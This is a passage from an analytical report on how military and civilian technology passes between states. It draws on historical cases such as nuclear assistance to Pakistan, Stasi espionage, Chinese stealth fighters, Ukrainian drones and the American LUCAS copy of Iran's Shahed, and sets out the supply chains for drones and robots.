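Montgomery sorts the routes differently, according to whether the recipient buys, begs, steals or copies. Buying includes any use of the market, legal or not. The Chinese appliance maker Midea acquired advanced robotics by taking over the German firm Kuka. Other buyers hide their purchases by importing controlled goods into a country with weak export checks and then shipping them on. Knowledge can also leak through the market by accident, as when India gave away technical specifications of centrifuge parts while looking for outside contractors for its centrifuge programme.

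Begging means getting help directly from another government. France, for example, helped Israel build a plutonium plant. The project involved hundreds of French employees, including engineers used to running very large projects. Israel struggled to replace them after France ended most of its assistance.

Stealing means espionage, while copying, in Montgomery's sense, means learning from a demonstration that something is possible. After American F-117 stealth aircraft flew in the 1991 Gulf War, Russia and China invested heavily in stealth and in sensors that could detect it. They also used spies to seek the details, but they learned from the demonstration alone that the effort was worthwhile.

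Buying and begging are both forms of transacting, but separating them is useful for the United States and China because, since American arms sales ended, almost everything Americans have willingly passed to China has gone through companies, universities and individuals. A government can end its own aid programme with one decision, but supervising thousands of private deals is much harder.

Copying fits best under making, since the recipient still does the development work. Montgomery excludes wholly independent development because nothing passes between states. A country that invents something alone still faces the same obstacles in producing it and building it into its forces.

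### Importing, digesting, absorbing and re-innovating

Chinese planners describe acquisition as a sequence in which a country imports a technology, digests it, absorbs it and then re-innovates. The idea became prominent with the government's science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020, which aimed to make China less dependent on foreign technology. In 2018 the US Trade Representative cited the sequence as evidence that Beijing meant to replace foreign companies with Chinese ones.

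Importing brings in equipment, designs or foreign experts. Engineers digest a technology by taking it apart, training on it and working out the reasons for its design. The technology is absorbed once Chinese factories can make it reliably, mostly with Chinese suppliers. Re-innovation means changing the design so that it performs better or does something new.

High-speed rail is the usual example of success. From 2004 China's railway ministry bought trains from Japanese, German, French and Canadian companies on condition that they shared technology with Chinese train makers. Kawasaki, one of the Japanese suppliers, later complained that Chinese companies were presenting modified Japanese designs as their own. In 2017 China began running the Fuxing, a Chinese-designed train that travels at up to 350 kilometres an hour. By 2023 Chinese companies had built a high-speed line in Indonesia.

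The sequence describes what happens after a technology arrives, so it is compatible with the distinction between making, transacting and taking. It can start with a purchase or a theft, and a single project can move through several modes. In the 1990s Russia licensed China to build Su-27 fighters. Chinese engineers then produced their own version, the J-11B, which Russian officials regarded as an unlicensed copy. The project had begun as transacting and become making and, in Russia's view, taking. China still imported Russian engines for years because its own were not good enough.

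The 2006 plan warned that countries importing technology without digesting it would fall further behind, and that nobody would sell China the core technologies in the most important fields. Many Americans expected China to get stuck before re-innovation. Jake Sullivan, US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, recalls in *Foreign Affairs* that for decades Washington saw China as a copycat that would ultimately depend on Western technology. This expectation proved wrong in several industries, including high-speed rail.

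### How the modes compare

The table compares the modes on the features that matter most to a recipient and its rival. The evidence comes from very different technologies, so the entries are tendencies with many exceptions.

| | Making | Transacting | Taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets from others | Published knowledge, and sometimes proof that the thing can work | Objects, written knowledge and, if experts come too, tacit knowledge | Objects and written knowledge, but rarely tacit knowledge |
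| Speed | Slow at first, faster for later versions | Fast for finished products, years for the ability to make them | Fast to obtain, often slow to reproduce |
| Cost | High spending on research, including on failures | A price, a share of profits or access to a market | Cheap to obtain, expensive to check and reproduce; risk of punishment |
| Dependence on the supplier | Low, except for imported parts and machines | High until the recipient can make it alone | No contract to cancel, but no help with faults |
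| Visibility to the rival | Partial, through papers, patents and tests | Usually high, through contracts and customs records | Low until somebody discovers the theft or tracks orders for parts |
| Can the recipient go on to lead? | Yes | Yes, if it learns to design as well as produce | Yes, but only with strong research of its own |

Taking a technology costs more than the theft itself, which is usually cheap, because the recipient then has to find out whether what it stole is complete and correct. Montgomery gives the example of the Soviet Union, whose spies obtained American atomic bomb plans during the Second World War. Lavrentiy Beria and Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, kept the plans from the designers and used them mainly to check the designers' work. Soviet scientists could not trust the stolen information, so they had to analyse and verify all of it again.

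It is unclear whether the spying saved any time. The Soviets chose to build an American-style bomb first, which delayed a much better design of their own, and they were short of uranium, which the stolen plans could not provide. Keeping the plans from the designers may have helped in the long run, because they had to acquire the tacit knowledge themselves.

### Cases that do not fit

Many of the ways technology moves between the United States and China are hard to place in any of the three modes. For example, a scientist who publishes a paper consents to anyone reading it, including engineers at a foreign weapons laboratory. This resembles transacting, but there is no buyer or contract, and nobody can deny access to one reader without denying it to the rest. Readers also have to do much of the making themselves, since papers leave out most of the know-how.

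An open-weight model gives recipients more than a paper does, because anyone can download its trained parameters and have a working product. The developer cannot then cut off their access, so they depend on it only for later versions. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is harder to classify as transacting or taking, because a developer may sell access to a model's outputs while forbidding customers to train rival models on them.

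When an engineer changes employer, the engineer and the new employer agree to the move, but the old employer would usually prefer to keep the engineer's knowledge to itself, and the government may also object. If the engineer brings only skill and experience, the new employer has transacted for them, but if the engineer also copies confidential files, the new employer gets those by taking. Montgomery mentions that China hired a designer of the American B-2 stealth bomber to work on an exhaust system that would make its cruise missiles harder to detect. The engineer agreed to the work, but some of the knowledge was secret and belonged to the US government, and an American jury convicted the engineer in 2010.

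A minority investment may transfer no technology. Founders may agree to sell an investor a tenth of their start-up, but what the investor learns depends on access, such as a board seat or laboratory visits. The founders might share their methods willingly, or the investor might use that access to learn things they did not mean to reveal. Some governments screen even small investments because of this risk.

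Finally, defenders sometimes capture a tool from an attacker. If hackers break into a network and leave their software behind, the network's owners can study and reuse it. This counts as taking because the hackers did not consent, even though the defenders did not break into anything. Weapons lost in the field can be taken in the same way. Montgomery notes, for instance, that Iran reconstructed an American Global Hawk drone after shooting it down.

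Published papers and open-weight models are the most serious problem for the three-way distinction, because their owners consent to the transfer but give up the control a seller would have. The simplest fix is to split transacting into deals with a chosen recipient and releases to everyone. It also helps to distinguish the owner's consent from that of the owner's government. For example, a distributor who smuggles chips to China sells them willingly, but the US government forbids the sale. Captured tools require a smaller change, dropping the assumption that taking is always a crime.

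These changes affect what the leading state can do. It can punish a smuggler or forbid a company to sign a deal, but once a developer has released a technology to everyone, the state can only try to stop the next release.

### Foreign help and nuclear weapons

The best evidence on whether the mode of acquisition matters comes from nuclear weapons, because historians know roughly who helped whom and when each country got the bomb. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tests whether "sensitive" nuclear assistance makes a state more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Assistance is sensitive if a capable supplier helps design a weapon, hands over a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps build a plant that could produce it. Ordinary reactors, missiles and scientific exchanges do not count.

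Kroenig expects such help to work because the recipient can start from a proven design, learn from experienced people, save money and finish before other countries can stop it. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational.

The data cover 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Kroenig's statistical model estimates how likely a state without nuclear weapons is to acquire them at any given time, taking account of its wealth, industry, rivals, allies and political system. This likelihood was about eight times as high for states that had received sensitive assistance as for otherwise similar states.

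States that want nuclear weapons are more likely to seek help, which could exaggerate the estimated effect of that help. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis with only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, and the risk was still more than four times as high for recipients. But this estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 17 times.

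The imprecision is unsurprising, since only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Removing any one of the three did not change the main result. But nine of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list had not acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, so assistance was usually not enough. Kroenig also presents Egypt as having failed because nobody would help it, although the same list includes French help with plutonium technology in 1980.

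Industrial capacity had a much larger effect than foreign help. A country counted as having this capacity if it made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Such countries had about 31 times other countries' risk of acquiring nuclear weapons.

Montgomery argues that nuclear assistance often fails to help and can even slow a programme down. The states that seek help are often the least able to use it, and help can tempt them into a design that is too difficult. Pakistan had planned a simple centrifuge with a single rotor, but A. Q. Khan's stolen drawings were for a machine with several rotors joined by flexible bellows. That machine had to accelerate through speeds at which the rotor vibrates dangerously, which the simpler one avoided. Switching to the stolen design meant changing all of Pakistan's enrichment plans. Rivalry between the country's uranium and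 plutonium programmes caused further trouble, and hardly anyone supervised Khan.

The switch helps to explain why, in Scott Kemp's comparison, Pakistan's centrifuge took six years and simpler home-grown designs took two. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) draws on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic one without foreign help. In the MIT News interview *Scott Kemp on rethinking nuclear security efforts*, he adds that the hard part is knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they lacked this knowledge.

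Kemp's contrast does not isolate the effect of theft, because Pakistan was building a more ambitious machine, which would have taken longer even with complete drawings. Still, Pakistan probably would not have attempted that machine so early if Khan had not stolen the design.

Pakistan's later progress was quicker. Aftergood (2009), in *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program*, reports Khan's claim that the country first enriched uranium in April 1978 and had a weapon ready by December 1984. Khan had reason to boast, and Kroenig dates the first Pakistani weapon to 1990. Either way, China provided enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Pakistan's case therefore supports both sides of the debate. Its stolen drawings led to a slow and difficult centrifuge programme, while a willing supplier gave it a proven bomb design and people who knew how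 to run a plant.

Kroenig and Montgomery also partly answer different questions. Kroenig estimates whether help makes a country more likely to get the bomb at all, while Kemp's figures show how long one component took. Foreign help could save some programmes that would otherwise have failed and delay others that would have succeeded without it.

*Supply to Deny* raises a separate objection, that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overshadowed the ways nuclear supply has helped prevent proliferation. Montgomery suggests that exports in general might do this by making a recipient dependent, discouraging it from developing its own version, and giving the supplier opportunities to watch or sabotage what it sold. Supporters of selling American chips to China make a similar argument about dependence.

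### What the nuclear evidence implies for China

China is one of Kroenig's three successes. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for China's enrichment and plutonium plants and trained Chinese technicians, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. But China might have built a plutonium bomb just as soon on its own, so even here Soviet help may have changed how China got the bomb more than how soon.

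Kroenig's result on industrial capacity is also of limited use here because it compares countries above and below a low threshold that China passed long ago. It cannot show how much a country that already makes more steel than any other would benefit from added capacity. It does suggest that foreign help matters less than what the recipient can already do.

For a country as capable as China, the more relevant risk is following someone else's design, which affected the Soviet Union as well as Pakistan. A Chinese team that reproduces an American system may spend years on a design that the United States has already improved or abandoned.

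A nuclear programme also has a fairly clear end point, because even a crude bomb is a powerful deterrent. AI and cyber capabilities keep changing, so a stolen AI system will be worth little to a recipient that takes six years to master it. A recipient that can learn in months may benefit from every new release.

### What East Germany gained by spying

The best measurements of how much espionage benefits a country's economy come from East Germany. Its security ministry, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in the West and kept a database of the scientific and technical information they sent. The database survived the end of the regime by luck, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used it to estimate how much East German industry gained from the espionage.

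Their 2017 working paper, also called *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, explains the method in detail. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the Stasi's own keywords, such as "microcomputer" and "metallurgy", to assign the items to 16 industries. Computers and electronics received by far the most. The median informant sent four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

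They then compared the flow of information into each industry with later changes in its total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They measured the productivity gap between each East German industry and its West German counterpart, and accounted for the initial gap and the number of patents each side applied for.

East German industries that received more stolen information narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information was associated with a 6.9 percentage point fall in the log productivity gap. Spies may have targeted West German industries when their productivity was about to change for other reasons, so Glitz and Meyersson also examined what happened when particular informants stopped reporting. The effect was, if anything, slightly larger. They found no similar effect on the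 gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which had no access to the Stasi's information.

The estimated overall benefit of espionage was modest in the 2017 working paper and larger in the 2020 published article. The working paper puts the average productivity gap between West and East Germany in 1989 at 189 percent and estimates that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. If the gap means how far West German productivity exceeded East German productivity, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been only about 2 percent lower without espionage. The article estimates that this ratio would have been 13.3 percent lower. Both find that a few high-quality items produced most of the gain, and that industries closer to the West German level gained more, which fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

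Spying helped East Germany's electronics industry but left it far behind. According to the working paper, the industry's productivity gap would have reached 562 percent in 1989 without espionage, instead of 416 percent. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered several sets of material in 1988. East German leaders showed off a prototype that September, but the country never made the chip in large numbers.

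Espionage also tended to replace research at home. The working paper found that industries that received more stolen information later did less research of their own, as measured by patent applications. The historian Kristie Macrakis had earlier argued that the whole programme failed because secrecy hindered the open exchange that science needs and theft diverted resources from invention. Glitz and Meyersson agree that home research suffered but conclude that the productivity gains still made espionage a success. Their data end in 1989, so they could not observe what harm a longer period of reduced research would have done.

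### Espionage by a larger and more capable state

East Germany had few ways besides spying to get Western technology, because the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries. This makes the effect of its spying easier to measure, but the findings harder to apply to China. For most of the past four decades, Chinese companies could buy, license or read about much of what Chinese spies might steal, so the average theft may have added less. As American controls close legal routes, the value of stealing should rise. East Germany likewise relied more on the Stasi's espionage as the Western embargo tightened in the 1980s.

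China is also much closer to the technological frontier than East Germany was. If the German pattern holds, Chinese engineers should get more out of each stolen document, especially in fields where they are only slightly behind. In fields where China leads, such as batteries, there is less worth stealing, and American companies have more to gain from Chinese know-how.

It is harder to tell whether theft reduces China's own research. China spends about 2.7 percent of its national income on research and development, and its companies compete with one another far more than East Germany's state enterprises did. A company that relies on stolen designs risks losing to a domestic rival that invents something better. Theft could still displace some research without this being visible in total spending. Nobody knows how much more Chinese companies would have spent in a particular field if they had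 been unable to copy.

The East German estimates measure civilian productivity, not the quality of weapons. On the military side, Montgomery cites an assessment that cyber espionage tends to supplement China's own research, foreign purchases and traditional spying, and is not the main driver of its military modernisation.

Early American history also shows that a country can steal technology and still become a leader. Glitz and Meyersson cite work by the historian Doron Ben-Atar on American agents who searched Britain for new machines in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Because the machines alone were not enough, the agents also looked for skilled workers who could run and maintain them.

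## Robots and drones: how far complex hardware can be copied

A country that starts late can borrow what others paid to discover and avoid their mistakes, which the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the "advantage of backwardness". In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that rising powers have lost most of this advantage in advanced weapons because the weapons have become so complex. A few skilled workers could explain an eighteenth-century British machine, but nobody understands all of the roughly 300,000 components in a modern fighter aircraft.

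### Why complexity should make copying harder

Their argument starts from growing complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and tens of thousands in the 1950s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 uses 1.7 million and the F-35 uses 5.6 million. Any part can interfere with another, so the number of potential problems grows faster than the number of parts. Among 300 components there are about 45,000 possible pairs, and among 300,000 there are about 45 billion. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do.

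Complex hardware also requires an imitator to have more industrial capacity before it starts. Early in the twentieth century, a country with good general industry could use it to make weapons. Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Stealth aircraft require a precision that few civilian factories need. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make such an aircraft visible to radar. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. A state can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks, as the Soviet Union did in the early 1980s when it bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export rules.

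The last step in the argument is that as weapons become more complex, more of the know-how needed to make them is tacit and held by whole organisations. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a project of that size could explain only a small part of it. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material, it found few records of the process, and nearly all the experts had left. Reproducing the material took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

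If this is right, an imitator has to build an advanced arms industry and then repeat much of the innovator's trial and error. Gilli and Gilli claim that China cannot catch up in a fraction of the time, or at a fraction of the cost, that the United States needed, but they do not claim that it is bound to fail.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

They test the argument on two rising powers a century apart. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed entirely with big guns, which made all earlier battleships obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond. It had little more than a decade of experience building its own warships. Its yards had known about the new concept since 1903 but kept drawing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had also obstructed research on turbines.

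Germany caught up within three to five years anyway. By 1910–11, German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. Six inches of armour from the German firm Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches of British armour. In the naval battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

China had far more outside help in its attempt to match the F-22. Besides the espionage and the Russian and Israeli assistance already described, its engineers could examine an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999. The government also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But the J-20 entered service in 2017, some twenty years after work began, without its intended engine. An engine of that type had exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three of the four J-20s displayed at the 2018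 Zhuhai airshow flew with Russian engines.

The F-22 also took about twenty years, so Gilli and Gilli conclude that copying saved China little time. But American engineers had already built the F-117 when they began the F-22, whereas the only combat aircraft Chinese engineers had produced were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The Chinese engineers had more to learn but took about as long, which suggests that foreign knowledge helped. The cost comparison is also weak. Gilli and Gilli cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, and describe the saving as 14 to 20 percent, but those figures imply 16 to 30 percent. Unit prices also leave out most of the cost of development, where copying should save the most.

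Two cases cannot isolate the effect of complexity. Germany in 1906 was among the world's leaders in steel, chemicals and optics, so it may have caught up because it was already strong in the industries needed to build battleships. Gilli and Gilli would accept this, since they argue that general industrial strength was enough to catch up in 1906 but no longer is. Japan is a useful check because by the 1980s it was rich, led the world in much of high technology and had received decades of American help with weapons production. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C from which Japan developed it, and cost at least twice as much to produce.

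### What the critics dispute

*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) contains two critics' responses to the article and a reply by Gilli and Gilli, published in the same journal as the article. Horowitz had a stake in the debate because he had argued that adoption depends mainly on money and organisation. Gilli and Gilli quote his earlier view that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and a warning that links with commercial industry could make military technology "lootable". They think that the hardware itself is often the obstacle. Each view fits some weapons better than others. Hardware is the main obstacle with jet engines, because an air force cannot make up for a bad engine by reorganising, while organisation matters more with quadcopters, which an army can have in large numbers and still use badly.

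In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the defence scholar Robert Farley accepted Gilli and Gilli's argument for very advanced systems that draw on much of a country's industry, but questioned how far it applies to other military technology. Gilli and Gilli defended their argument in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), stressing that advanced weapons allow very little error. Even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. This is a good defence of their claim about fighters, but it also implies that the claim is weaker for equipment whose failure a military can tolerate.

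In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the brothers recall that political scientists most often objected that a determined government will find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that some production methods take so much experience to master that determination does little to speed up the process. China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s. Gady also suggested that China gets better value from anti-ship missiles, which cost up to just over $1 million each, than the United States gets from a $13 billion aircraft carrier. Gilli answered that China is also building carriers, fighters and submarines, so its leaders evidently do not think missiles are enough.

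### Chinese combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

J-20 production since 2019 provides a further test. In September 2025 photographers spotted a J-20 whose construction number marked it as the 300th, according to the EurAsian Times. The United States bought only 187 F-22s for service before it stopped production. FlightGlobal reports an estimate by the analyst J. Michael Dahm, based on satellite images, that the Chengdu factory has five J-20 production lines and could be making as many as 100 a year. Outsiders have to infer such figures from factory floor space or, as TWZ's *How Many J-20 Stealth Fighters Does China Actually Have* explains, from the numbers painted on individual jets.

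China's second stealth fighter, the J-35A, entered service in mid-2025. By November 2026 China was already giving it more powerful engines and better sensors, as El Español's *China moderniza el caza J-35A tras solo un año en servicio* (2026) reports. Pakistani officials say China has offered Pakistan 40 of the jets, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026).

None of this shows that the Chinese aircraft match American ones. The J-35 looks remarkably like the F-35, and Honrada (2026), in *US F-35 supply-chain leaks aiding and abetting China’s rival J-35*, blames decades of Chinese espionage and American supply-chain failures for exposing the F-35 programme. But a specialist quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) thinks the J-35 reproduces the F-35's features but prioritises hardware over adaptable software. If so, China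 has been better at copying what can be seen in drawings and photographs than what cannot, as Gilli and Gilli would expect.

Engines were China's clearest weakness in 2019. Photographs since 2023 show J-20s flying with the WS-15, the engine their designers originally wanted, but outsiders do not know how long it lasts between overhauls. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) predicted gradual progress on engines, according to a passage posted in *PLA Air Force news, pics and videos*, a defence forum thread. The poster complained that the report omitted the J-35A and the newest J-20s, which were already in service.

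Chinese engineers have also moved beyond aircraft they could have copied. In December 2024, two large tailless combat aircraft appeared over Chengdu and Shenyang, and neither closely resembles anything the United States has shown in public.

Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that theft did not give China a quick copy of the F-22. Their expectation that the American lead would last looks weaker, because the trial and error that delayed the first J-20s also trained the people who built the later ones.

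### Large drones

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, applied the same reasoning to drones. China had just displayed a mock-up of the CH-7, a stealth drone that resembles the American X-47B, and some commentators concluded that China had overtaken the United States or soon would. Gilli and Gilli replied that people can learn almost nothing about a drone's sensors or software from a photograph. They gave 5.9 defects per thousand lines of code as an example of a fairly low error rate, which would still mean about 33,000 defects in a program as long as the F-35's.

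Caution about China's CH-7 drone was justified. Chinese state media announced its first flight only in December 2025, seven years after the mock-up appeared. The American X-47B drone had landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013.

China's older armed drones, such as the Wing Loong II and the CH-4, look much like the American Reaper and cost far less. Their record suggests that it is easier to copy an airframe than to make it dependable. In 2019 an American inspector general reported that Iraq, which had bought more than ten CH-4s, had only one fully fit to fly because of maintenance problems. Iraq's own maintenance crews may have been partly at fault.

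After an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, Tehran claimed to have reverse-engineered it. Gilli and Gilli saw no evidence that Iran had copied anything except the frame. But in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers described as an imitation of the RQ-170. Iran had gone further than Gilli and Gilli thought and had at least made a copy that could fly, although this does not show that it had matched the original's sensors.

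Either side may have less to copy in newer designs. In September 2025 China paraded several uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside piloted ones. Janes judged that two were probably prototypes for operational testing. The US Air Force's first two aircraft of this kind made their maiden flights in August and October that year, so the two countries seem to be developing them at about the same time.

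Gilli and Gilli also argued that a stealth drone adds little unless the satellites, data links and crews around it are equally good. This has held up fairly well for large drones, but it led them to a much worse prediction about drones in general. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", and that drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures. The next year Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour, and since 2022 both sides in Ukraine have used small drones on a scale few people had foreseen.

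### Small drones and ground robots

The premises about complexity do not hold for the drones that matter most in Ukraine. A workshop there can build a small attack drone for roughly $500 from motors, cameras, radios and batteries that manufacturers developed for hobbyists. These parts already fit together, so the builder avoids most of the integration work that delayed the J-20. The drones also do not have to be very reliable, because if one in five crashes on the way to its target, the operator can launch another.

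Designs also change within months. In 2024 Russian troops began flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming, and Ukrainian units soon fielded their own. Soldiers could see how the Russian drone worked by examining a recovered one, and both sides could order the cable from China. If an imitator took two years to copy such a drone, the enemy would already have learned to stop it.

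The advantage therefore goes to whoever can make huge numbers cheaply and change the design faster than the enemy can adapt. The United States has struggled with both. *Ukraine's battlefield drone experience heads to America* (Udinmwen 2026) reports that American officials want Ukraine's know-how after admitting that their own output trails Ukraine's by millions of drones a year. American factories are also due to build the Magura, a Ukrainian sea drone that has sunk Russian warships, according to *Ukraine's Magura drone heads to America after sinking warships* (Udinmwen 2026). The United States wants the experience of people who have changed their designs every few weeks under fire, since it already understands how a quadcopter works. It can learn much more of this from a willing partner than from a captured drone.

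The US government is also trying to buy drones in large numbers. The Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in October 2026 that Pete Hegseth had asked Congress for $50 billion for them (Loginova's *Запрыгнуть в уходящий поезд*).

Ground robots are developing in a similar way, though fewer of them have seen combat. ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026) describes a squad of four-legged "robot wolves" that the state arms maker Norinco showed at the 2026 Zhuhai airshow. They share a standard chassis that can carry sensors, a robotic arm, an automatic rifle or rocket launchers. A display can't show how well the robots cope with mud or jamming, but a common chassis makes them easier to mass-produce.

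Some of the knowledge behind cheap legged robots came from work published in the United States. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released the design of the compact motor units in their Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot, and Chinese suppliers were soon selling copies of the units, including to Western laboratories. The Chinese company Unitree priced its basic Go2 robot from about $1,600, while the American company Boston Dynamics launched Spot at about $75,000. Spot is a sturdier industrial machine, so cheaper manufacturing explains only part of the gap.

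### Who makes the parts

Small drones and legged robots depend on a chain of suppliers that begins with the makers of rare-earth magnets. These strong magnets make motors light and powerful enough to spin a propeller or move a leg. The International Energy Agency estimates that China made 94 percent of the main type of these magnets in 2024. Chinese factories also dominate the production of small motors, partly because the magnets are made nearby.

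Batteries determine how long a robot or drone can run, and China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Sensor production is spread across more countries. Sony of Japan is the largest maker of camera chips, and American and European companies make good thermal cameras. But Chinese companies sold about nine-tenths of the laser scanners fitted to cars in 2024, and many robots use similar scanners to navigate.

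Assembly is cheapest where these suppliers are close together. The Chinese company DJI sells well over half the world's civilian drones. Chinese factories installed 54 percent of all new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, so they have plenty of experience making and using robots.

The United States is stronger in computing and software. American companies such as Nvidia design many of the processors that let a machine recognise objects, although most are made in Taiwan. Volunteers and companies in many countries maintain free, open-source programs for basic flight, such as ArduPilot and PX4. Software that can find a target through smoke and jamming is much scarcer, and its developers need combat data to improve it.

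| Link in the chain | Who is strongest | How a rival can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets and motors | China, by a wide margin | Buy them, or spend years building mines, refineries and factories |
| Batteries | China, followed by South Korea and Japan | Buy them from allies at a higher price |
| Sensors | Divided among China, Japan, the United States and Europe | Buy most types commercially |
| Processors | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | Buy or smuggle them; very hard to make |
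| Airframe and assembly | China for small machines | Easy to copy, hard to match on price |
| Autonomy software | Basic programs are open to all; the United States is strong in advanced ones | Download the basics and develop the rest with combat data |
| Trained units | Ukraine and Russia | Learn from a partner or from fighting |

The last link depends on adoption capacity. Neither the United States nor China has fought a war in which both sides used millions of small drones.

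American companies could replace most Chinese parts, but doing so would be expensive. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would cost about $46,000 to build with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. A military could ignore the difference for a handful of elite machines, but it could end up affording fewer of the weapons that it expects to lose by the thousand every week.

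### Restrictions on drones, robots and parts

Both governments have tried to reduce their exposure or exploit the other's. Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones in 2019 and extended the ban to other federal agencies in 2023, mainly out of fear that the drones could send data to Beijing. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country, which keeps them off the American market. Americans can keep using drones they already own, and shops can still sell models the commission approved earlier. In January 2026 the commission exempted, for about a year, drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those with enough American content.

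The US government has moved more slowly on ground robots than on drones. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, and members of Congress have proposed banning federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoid robots.

These measures limit what Americans can buy, so they do little to stop technology from reaching China. They are meant to give American suppliers a protected market in which to grow. In the meantime, American police forces, farmers and film crews pay more for drones, and fewer Americans may learn to fly them.

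China restricts supply instead. In September 2023 it began to require export licences for certain drone engines, lasers, radios and infrared cameras, and in April 2025 it did the same for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It has also targeted individual companies. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the best-known American maker of small drones, after Skydio sold some to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main source of batteries and had to limit customers to one battery per drone.

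China has not applied the controls even-handedly. The Pentagon passage quoted in *PLA Air Force news, pics and videos* describes continued Chinese exports of microelectronics and small turbojet engines for Russian military drones. China will also lose leverage as a parts supplier if it cuts off supplies too often, because each cut-off gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. In March 2025, for example, the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 small attack drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components.

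### An American copy of an Iranian drone

The leading power also copies weaker states when they have a better idea. Iran's Shahed-136 is a slow, propeller-driven drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and crashes into its target. The drone is partly a copy, since its engine closely follows a German design. Russia has fired thousands of them at Ukraine. In July 2025 the Pentagon unveiled an American version, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, describes LUCAS as reverse-engineered from the Shahed and reports that American forces first used it in combat in February 2026, in strikes on Iran.

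LUCAS went from public display to combat in seven months, while the J-20 took about seven years to get from its first flight into service. The Shahed was easy to copy because it has a simple airframe and a small piston engine, and it never has to land. The United States also had more experience building aircraft than Iran, which designed the Shahed.

American engineers could have built a drone like this decades earlier, but they had no customer for one because the US military preferred missiles that were more accurate and far more expensive. The Shahed's record in Ukraine showed that a cheap, slow weapon could still exhaust an enemy's air defences. Chinese companies have displayed similar drones, so both great powers seem to have learned from the same third country, as Resende-Santos would expect.

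Having the design did not enable the United States to match Iranian or Russian production volumes. In November 2026 the American company Machina received $9 million to prove that it can build LUCAS with robots at remote locations, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026). *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that the US Army is still working out how its units would use the drones against targets such as warships.

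### Which machines spread by which route

One-way attack drones like the Shahed, fibre-optic drones and the motor units of legged robots all spread by copying. An engineer can see how they work by taking one apart, and a slightly worse copy is still useful.

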